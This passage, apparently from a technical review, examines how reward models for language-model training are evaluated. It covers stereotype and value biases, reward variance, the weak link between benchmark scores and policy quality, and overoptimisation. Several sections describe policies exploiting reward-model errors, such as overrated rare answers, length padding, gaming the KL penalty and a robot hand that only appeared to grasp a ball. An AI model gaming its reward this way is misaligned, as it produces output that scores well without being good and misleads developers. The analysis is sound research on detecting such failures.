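Biases can also hide in an average by cancelling each other. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), the main test of social bias uses StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical way to continue a short text. An unbiased reward model should prefer each about half the time. Over all 2,123 pairs, Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model, v0.2, chose the anti-stereotypical continuation 49% of the time. By category, the results were:

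| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |

The pattern is common. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the reverse.

RewardBench scores predict some social judgments quite well. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a rank correlation of 0.80 between the RewardBench score and average accuracy on tests of safety, moral norms and ethics, where each pair has a right answer. The correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender, though the gender result could be due to chance. The positive correlations come mostly from differences between families of base models, and they disappear within families. Some base models tend to do well on both RewardBench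 and the tests of racial and religious bias, so a better score doesn't itself seem to reduce either bias.

The bias results also depend on the choice of test and, heavily, on the wording of the prompt. The reward model ArmoRM showed almost no gender bias on WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet among the five models studied in depth. Another model, InternLM2-7B, ranked an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, which could suggest that it penalises stereotypes more than incoherence. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, however, it preferred the coherent sentence by a wide margin. The signs in the table are more reliable than the exact percentages, except for religion, where there are too few pairs to trust even the sign.

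### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models inherit some of their preferences from the pretrained models they are built on, rather than from their labels or preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models from RewardBench, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one's top answers were variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one's were variations of "Freedom".

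The new study tested this on 54 versions of the question, using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value: agency (success, skill) and communion (friendship, family). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect was medium-sized. Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. On average, Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

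Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before any training on preferences. To see whether preference data removes it, they trained pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 preference pairs from another source, it mostly disappeared. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

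The largest of these runs used 106,000 pairs, so we don't know whether Skywork's 26 million would erase the difference. One-word answers are also very different from what chatbots write. Still, Christian and colleagues have found a kind of error that never shows up in pairwise accuracy. The question about the greatest thing has no correct answer, so a benchmark of checkable pairs would leave it out. But if two reward models learn from the same people's choices and consistently differ on what those people value, at least one of them is wrong.

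### When such faults matter

An obvious objection is that every classifier has faults like these. Wu and colleagues cite work in which small changes in wording badly degraded the performance of sentiment classifiers, and Zhilin Wang gave sentiment classification as an example of a solved problem. If failing on unusual inputs meant a problem was open, hardly any problem in machine learning would be solved.

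Some of these errors may matter little in practice. A chatbot policy rarely writes misspelled answers, so a reward model that misjudges them does little harm in training. Many users misspell words in their prompts, but the reward model compares answers to the same prompt, so those typos matter only if they change the ranking. When a developer uses the reward model to filter data or choose the best of four answers, they can measure how often it randomly reverses a ranking and perhaps accept those errors if they are occasional.

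The reply is much weaker for faults that are consistent across prompts and easy for the policy to reach. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers end by assuring the reader that the answer is safe and reliable, and the reward model adds a fixed bonus for such endings. With the same penalty as in the earlier examples ($\beta = 0.05$), a bonus of 0.1 would raise their frequency to about 7% at the PPO optimum, and a bonus of 0.5 would raise it to 99.6%. Real training runs would change the frequency less, but a policy can exploit length or Markdown in the same way.

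Stereotypes and inherited values meet the same two conditions, since a policy can always shift its emphasis slightly towards freedom or love. They are also harder to notice than padding. A developer who reads a few hundred answers will notice that the answers have grown longer, but might miss that the advice has become slightly more individualistic.

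## Why an accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly

Even a reward model that always prefers the right answer can train a policy badly, because training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on which answer scores higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy far more slowly than one that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly. If so, the argument that reward modelling is solved fails at its last premise, that accuracy on pairs is enough for optimisation.

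### A case with three answers

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time, and their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model A ranks them correctly but with tiny gaps between their scores. Reward model B scores the best answer highest but swaps the other two.

| | True worth | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
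| Middling answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Worst answer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. To see what such a method does with these scores, take the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number per answer. The first small training step raises the policy's average true worth at a rate of

$$\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(g_i-\bar g)(r_i-\bar r)$$

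where $\pi_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, $g_i$ its true worth and $r_i$ its score, and the bars mark the policy's averages. Under model A this comes to $(0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.01)/9$, or about 0.0011. Under model B it is $(0.5 \times 0.5)/9$, or about 0.028, which is 25 times as fast. B's mistake does have a cost, since training on the true worth would be twice as fast again, but A's tiny gaps cost much more.

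More training may not close the gap between policies trained with A and B. With the drift penalty that Malik and colleagues used ($\beta = 0.05$), a policy trained to the optimum under A would give the best answer only 40% of the time, and its average worth would rise from 0.5 to just 0.57. Under B, it would give the best answer almost every time.

Best-of-N reverses the result. If the policy writes two answers and the reward model picks one, the pick is worth 0.72 on average with A and 0.61 with B. A does better because only the order of the answers matters, and A ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-N.

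### Three theorems about reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores with the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score on the same prompt. Answers count in proportion to how often the policy writes them. In the example, the variance is about 0.00007 under A and 0.17 under B, which is 2,500 times as large.

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the time that training needs to raise the policy's average reward by a set amount. Other things equal, this minimum is proportional to

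$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. The reason is that low variance makes the training objective almost flat, so each step changes the policy very little. The slope could in principle steepen quickly after a few steps, but the proof rules this out by showing that the rate at which the slope changes is also small.

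The theorem about accuracy shows that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and a very inaccurate one under which it is fast. The inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above the rest and can rank the rest backwards. If it does, only the pairs that include the good answer are in the right order, so its accuracy is $2/n$ for $n$ possible answers. Model B is this construction with three answers. With a thousand answers the accuracy would be 0.2%, and training would still be fast as long as the policy already wrote the good answer fairly often.

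Razin and colleagues also prove that different policies can need different reward models. For example, a prompt might have two good answers, with one reward model rewarding only the first and another rewarding only the second. A policy that almost never writes the second answer would learn almost nothing from the second reward model, because nearly everything it writes would get the same score. But a leaderboard gives each reward model a single rank for all policies.

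These results do not show that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly. The theorems are about speed, which matters because developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts. Over longer runs, accurate reward models are usually less prone to overoptimisation. The theorems also simplify real training by assuming exact gradients and very small steps, and those that compare reward models assume a policy with a separate parameter for every complete answer.

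### Does rescaling the scores help?

In the three-answer example, model A's only problem is the scale of its scores, which one line of code would fix. If a developer multiplies the scores by 50, the gaps become 0.5 and A trains twice as fast as B. This is equivalent to making the training steps 50 times larger and the penalty for drift 50 times weaker.

Razin and colleagues reply that, in practice, training estimates the policy's gradient from a sample of answers. When the variance is low, noise may dominate the estimate, and larger scores amplify the noise too. They report that rescaling didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments. The argument doesn't help much with a case like A, though, because the noise from sampling different answers scales with the score gaps, so rescaling doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio.

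Multiplying rewards by a constant doesn't fix small reward gaps well, because the same multiplier applies to every prompt. Suppose the typical gap between answers' rewards is 0.01 on tax questions and 0.5 on cooking questions. Multiplying by 50 turns these into 0.5 and 25, so cooking questions still have 50 times as much influence on each update. Razin and colleagues' proof also relies on reward models that use most of their range on answers the policy hardly ever writes. A larger multiplier would spread out the scores of common answers, but it would also give the rare ones enormous scores.

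Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, avoids the first problem by dividing the scores on each prompt by their spread on that prompt. However, if a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and the reward model scores "red" 0.01 above "violet", this division turns a harmless difference into a strong push towards "red". Rescaling enlarges a small gap whether the reward model has understated a real difference in quality or the answers are about equally good.

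### Experiments with a small policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgment, so "true quality" means ArmoRM's score. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. Some pairs were on-policy, meaning the policy itself had written the answers, and the rest were other models' answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the range of ArmoRM's scores without changing any rankings.

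| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

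They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance or training the policy. This would have undone any uniform shrinking of the ArmoRM scores, so the squeezed version's low variance isn't just an effect of scale.

Training on the squeezed model improved true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM, the model that defined true quality. But with longer training, quality under the learned reward models levelled off sooner and could fall.

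After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With only six reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The two negative correlations are well below that, and they depend heavily on the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. The experiment is decent evidence that variance matters, but it doesn't show that accuracy hurts.

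The five trained models also show a problem with testing reward models on other models' answers, as RewardBench does. Their ranking by UltraFeedback accuracy is almost the reverse of their ranking by on-policy accuracy. A developer who used UltraFeedback as a benchmark would pick the model trained without on-policy pairs, which is the worst of the five at judging the answers it would score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

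In another experiment, they used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training raised the reward it assigned the most, but true quality didn't rise to match. Variance alone is therefore no better a basis for choosing a reward model than accuracy alone. They repeated similar comparisons with GRPO, but they list no GRPO run for the squeezed model, which would have directly tested whether rescaling the rewards for each prompt lets that model train a policy well.

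### Early attempts to predict results from accuracy

Researchers had already noticed that a reward model's accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well it would train a policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the standard of true quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each of the 90 pairs, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it used the substitute.

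The rank correlation between a substitute reward model's accuracy on RewardBench pairs and the resulting improvement in the policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems harsh for best-of-N, but reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. The two methods differed most in mathematics, where accuracy on the mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics prompts but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that under PPO, training on one kind of prompt affects the answers to others.

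The most informative test pairs for best-of-N contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good answer and a middling one. This fits how PPO works, because it moves the policy towards better answers, which the reward model then has to rank.

Testing on the policy's own answers didn't consistently help. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, though the rise is within the margin of error. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' results, but the two experiments varied the reward models differently. Wen and colleagues flipped labels, which should make a reward model worse at judging everyone's answers, so almost any set of answers will reveal it. Razin and colleagues changed whose answers the reward models learned from, which made them better on some answers and worse on others. Public reward models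 differ in their training answers as well as their label quality, so on-policy accuracy is probably more important for them than Wen and colleagues' result suggests.

Frick and colleagues, who built PPE, also asked people to judge the trained policies. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and another of the 16 became the rejected one. The nine resulting chatbots then competed anonymously on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

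The original Llama model had an Arena score of 1178. Training it with five of the nine reward models raised its score to between 1189 and 1216. With the other four, its scores were slightly lower than the original, between 1172 and 1176, though these differences are within the margin of error. Those four included both of Skywork's first reward models, the larger of which had led RewardBench, and the largest reward model in the trial, which has 340 billion parameters. The gap between the best and worst scores means that people would prefer the best chatbot to the worst about 56% of the time.

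Among these reward models, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and human preference for the resulting chatbot. The negative sign could easily be luck, because they tested only nine models, chosen for doing well on RewardBench, and the scores fell in a narrow range. The result therefore isn't evidence that a higher score makes a reward model worse, but it does suggest that RewardBench could no longer identify the best of the leading models in 2024.

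PPE's own measures did better, with a correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation may also be luck, because Frick and colleagues compared a dozen measures in a dozen subject areas using the same nine outcomes. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged the reward models by accuracy in their weaker areas instead of on average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

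### Best-of-N and PPO on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran a larger comparison for RewardBench 2. In the best-of-N part, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the answers. Stronger policies got so many answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less, so the correlation may not hold for them.

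The PPO experiments used 17 of the paper's own reward models to train the same Tulu policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Tulu 3 8B DPO, an existing version trained with DPO on the same preference data, scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tulu, good | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
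| 3 built from Tulu, poor | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built from Llama Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 built from Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

RewardBench 2 did identify the bad reward models. The nine good ones differed by up to 18.7 points on the benchmark but by only 1.2 points after PPO, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. The correlation between their benchmark scores and PPO results was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The correlation with best-of-N results was 0.71, although much of that comes from the lowest-scoring model.

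One reason for the difference is that RewardBench 2 is itself a small best-of-N test, in which the reward model picks one answer out of four. Random mistakes do less damage in PPO. In best-of-N, every wrong pick goes straight to the user, while PPO combines updates from thousands of comparisons. If a reward model is right about 60% of the time and its errors are random, then out of every 100 comparisons, 60 push the policy the right way and 40 push it the wrong way, a net gain of 20. A reward model that is right 70% of the time has a net gain of 40, so it trains the policy faster, but both push the policy in the same direction and may bring it to much the same place. This wouldn't hold for consistent errors, which add up instead of cancelling.

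The failure of the Llama-based models is harder to explain. They had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-N results, but the highest-scoring one raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points under PPO. Malik and colleagues also tried a weaker penalty for drift, but the gap remained. They conclude that a reward model should share its origins with the policy. However, the models were already related, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT were both trained from the same pretrained Llama model.

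The Llama-based reward models did best in the best-of-N trial, where Tulu also wrote the answers, so misjudging Tulu's answers can't be the whole explanation for their poor results in training. The cause must be something best-of-N doesn't test, such as the size of the gaps between scores, or the answers the policy writes once training has changed it. Malik and colleagues mention the work on reward variance but don't report the variance of their own models, so we don't know which of these is the cause. The two models trained only on Skywork data were relatively weak at both tasks, which fits the simpler explanation that their training prompts were too different.

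### Does levelling off mean that reward models are good enough?

The results for the nine good Tulu-based models can also support the view that reward modelling is solved. If a reward model scoring 50 trains a policy as well as one scoring 68, the extra accuracy seems to have no practical value, and the best public models now score above 80. Malik and colleagues note that an earlier study also found little difference in PPO results between reward models of different accuracy.

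The data support the conclusion that gaining a few more benchmark points isn't worth the effort for short PPO runs on a policy like this one. But the policies may have levelled off for reasons unrelated to the reward models. Most of the nine tests have checkable answers, and an 8-billion-parameter policy can't learn much mathematics or general knowledge from reward scores. A trial with a perfect reward would show whether the reward models were the limit, but the study doesn't include one.

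Malik and colleagues also report the best intermediate version of each policy, across several training settings. This is sensible for a developer with good tests, but it hides any decline later in the run. Policies trained with two different reward models could reach the same peak, even if one of the reward models would ruin its policy soon afterwards.

The good Tulu-based reward models scored no higher than 68.5, and every reward model in the trial that scored higher was built from Llama Instruct, so the results can't show how a Tulu-based model scoring 80 would perform. They also give developers little reason to download whichever model leads the table, because the leader in this trial was nearly useless for PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's recipe and apply it to their own policy's base model. Zhilin Wang, by contrast, suggested that everyone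 should just use the Skywork model if its scores were real.

### Policies trained with Skywork's reward models

Liu and colleagues ran the policy-training trial that Wang had found missing from Skywork's paper. The trial also helps test whether better reward models still produce better policies. It used two policies, and the last two columns show averages over four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model used for training | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
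|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting point) | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B standard | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Here the policies keep improving all the way up to the best reward model, which raised both slightly above the official chat versions released by Meta and Alibaba, which average 40.2 and 51.2. Ranking the four reward models by their average over seven benchmarks gives the same order as ranking them by the results of either policy. Ranking them by RewardBench alone doesn't, because the older 27-billion-parameter model scores higher there than the new 4-billion-parameter one.

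The results conflict with a strict rule that reward models and policies must share their origins. The Qwen policy improved most with a Llama-based reward model, and even the older Llama-based one raised its average by 5.9 points. That older model made the Llama policy 1.6 points worse. A reward model's usefulness therefore seems to depend on the policy, as Razin and colleagues' theory predicts, but shared origins don't explain the dependence here.

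Some features of the trial favour the new reward models. Liu and colleagues took the training prompts from their own pool of preference data, so the new models had probably seen similar prompts, and Malik and colleagues' results suggest that this matters for PPO. Language models also grade the chat benchmarks and labelled most of Skywork's training pairs, so the grades and labels may reflect preferences that people don't share. The paper gives no margins of error. Still, a lead of 6.5 points over the older 27-billion-parameter model on the Llama policy is large, and these advantages are unlikely to explain all of it.

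Skywork's comparison with human judgments, described earlier, doesn't show whether people would share those preferences, because it also measures pairwise accuracy. Frick and colleagues had people vote between answers from trained policies, but Liu and colleagues report no such trial.

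## Overoptimisation: rare errors under strong selection

The Skywork trial gives one result per policy, so it can't show what longer training would have done. A reward model can rank nearly every pair of answers correctly and still do harm under strong optimisation, because best-of-N and PPO favour the answers with the highest scores, including some that the reward model overrates. The harder a developer optimises, the more the overrated answers matter, even if the policy normally writes very few of them.

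### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from a policy is bad, perhaps because it cites an invented study, and the reward model scores these bad answers above all the others. Suppose also that it ranks the remaining answers perfectly. It then makes mistakes only on pairs with exactly one bad answer, and the chance of drawing such a pair at random is

$$2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.2\%$$

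Its pairwise accuracy is therefore about 99.8%, well above the record of 97.8% on RewardBench.

Best-of-N picks a bad answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. The last column of the table shows the harm, assuming that the quality of ordinary answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a bad answer has a quality of −3.

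| Answers sampled | Chance of picking a bad answer | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

Quality peaks at about 70 samples. With 1,000 samples, the developer would do better to pick an answer at random, although the winning answer's score keeps rising as samples are added.

To keep the chance of a bad pick below 1%, this reward model would need a pairwise accuracy of 99.87% for best-of-16 and 99.998% for best-of-1,000. At 99.998% it would make about one mistake in 50,000 random pairs, and RewardBench has fewer than 3,000 pairs.

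Under PPO with $\beta = 0.05$, if all the ordinary answers had the same score and the bad answers scored only 0.35 points higher, the bad answers would make up half of the optimal policy's output.

Low error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, the loss from optimising the wrong reward. To measure regret, Wen and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy that has drifted equally far from the starting point. They divide the shortfall in true quality by the difference between the best and worst policies within that distance, so regret runs from 0 to 1. In the example, a policy that always gives a bad answer earns the highest possible reward, but its regret is 1 if no other answer is as bad.

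A policy reaches that point after a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If only one answer in a million were bad, pairwise accuracy would be 99.9998%, but the policy would only have to drift twice as far. No accuracy below 100% rules out high regret unless something also limits the drift.

The example is deliberately extreme, because the bad answers outrank every good one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that, on problems with checkable answers, best-of-N keeps improving if right answers dominate the very highest scores and can get worse if wrong answers do. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this decline in practice on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rises and then falls as standard best-of-N samples more answers.

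### The gold-model experiment

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before anyone measured it carefully, because tracking true quality throughout a training run takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as chosen. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

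The gold score first rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the curves well, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for drift. The two methods have separate coefficients. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so it grows very slowly with the number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

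Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO, with a gain of $\beta d$. The table gives these values for some made-up coefficients, with gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
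| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.25 | 4 (about 150 samples) | 1.0 | 16 |
| Best-of-N, more robust reward model | 1 | 0.125 | 16 (about 24 million samples) | 2.0 | 64 |
| PPO | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 |

Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak quality attainable under best-of-N, but reaching that peak takes about 160,000 times as many samples. A developer with a fairly robust reward model may therefore run out of computing power before reaching it.

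Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and with PPO, $\alpha$ was almost the same at every size. More data also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data did not change the gold score, whereas four times as much data improved it substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

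Noise alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Choosing high scores then always raises quality, but only by a fixed share of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real, no matter how strong the optimisation is. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that drift away from the reward model's training data. For example, a preference for longer answers may be right throughout the training data but wrong for the much longer answers the policy learns to write.

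One result gives some support for trusting benchmarks. Reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs seemed about equally robust, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data, although Gao and colleagues call the evidence weak. This test was much closer to how reward models are used than RewardBench is, because the pairs came from the policy itself and the loss accounts for score gaps.

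The gold model was itself a reward model, so the curves show how far the smaller models departed from its scores, not from people's judgments. If the gold model and the smaller models overrate the same answers, people would see quality fall before the gold score does. The gold model may also misjudge the strange answers that strong optimisation produces, so some of the measured fall could be its own error. Gao and colleagues also note that labels can differ from what people want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as though it was grasping a ball instead of grasping it.

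### Newer and larger reward models

Recent experiments use much stronger gold models and still find overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They prove that, under their assumptions, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

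where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further drift can't add to what the data supports, and it risks overoptimisation.

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the maximum gain surprisingly little. Skywork's training set grew by a factor of 325, from 80,000 pairs to 26 million. Under this formula, if $p$ is 1, that increase would raise the maximum gain by only about 22%.

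That calculation probably understates the benefit of more data, because the proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others'. Under that assumption, you can't learn anything about a third answer by comparing two others, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to another. The formula's shape still fits real models, though. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted relationship explained between 97% and 99% of the variation, and it held with noisy labels and different optimisation methods.

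In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied generative reward models for creative writing, where no program can check the answer. These are language models that write out a verdict on two stories. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from votes on Reddit stories. The researchers trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then repeatedly sampled new pairs of stories from a policy and trained that policy on the smaller judges' choices.

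One 4-billion-parameter policy rose to 803 on the gold judge's Elo scale, which rates policies by wins and losses, then fell to 501 as training continued. On the usual Elo formula, the gold judge would prefer the policy's best version to its last about 85% of the time. The policy was trained against an ordinary 4-billion-parameter judge, whose accuracy Raychev and colleagues had raised from 60% to 83% by training it to agree with the gold judge. A second policy, trained against the same judge without that extra training, stood at 542 after the same number of steps. The policy trained against the more accurate judge was better at its peak but ended slightly behind.

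Not every policy declined like this, and larger judges generally gave better results. The standard of quality is again a model, the gold judge. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes on stories written by people, but that is little evidence of how well it judges stories from a heavily optimised policy. Raychev and colleagues repeated some of the work with another judge, and the result was inconclusive.

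### Heavy-tailed errors and the penalty for drift

The KL penalty is meant to prevent overoptimisation, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward without limit by very rarely giving extremely overrated answers, while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

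For example, suppose an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case. Suppose also that the policy changes so that a fraction $10/t$ of its answers have errors above $t$, and otherwise behaves as before.

| Tail | $t$ | How often the policy gives such answers | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
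| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| Light | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Light | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can gain 20 points of reward with almost no KL divergence. It still gives ordinary answers 99.999% of the time, so its average true quality is no better than before. In the light-tailed case, the same strategy increases KL divergence by as much as it increases reward, however far into the tail the policy goes.

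The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to raise both reward and KL divergence. They think the problem is more likely if the developer caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence at a target.

They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Their tests on two open reward models suggest that the tails are light in practice. Scores for answers written by Llama 2 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for texts that one of the reward models would score extremely highly. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

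The independence assumption is much harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but makes unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. Exceptionally good answers are rarer than middling answers with large positive errors, so the highest scores mostly go to middling answers. Under strong enough selection, average quality falls back to where it started, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

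A reward with a fixed maximum prevents the catastrophic case, but it wouldn't protect the developer in the one-in-a-thousand example, because the bad answers there only need the highest scores, not enormous ones.

### Benchmarks that predict overoptimisation

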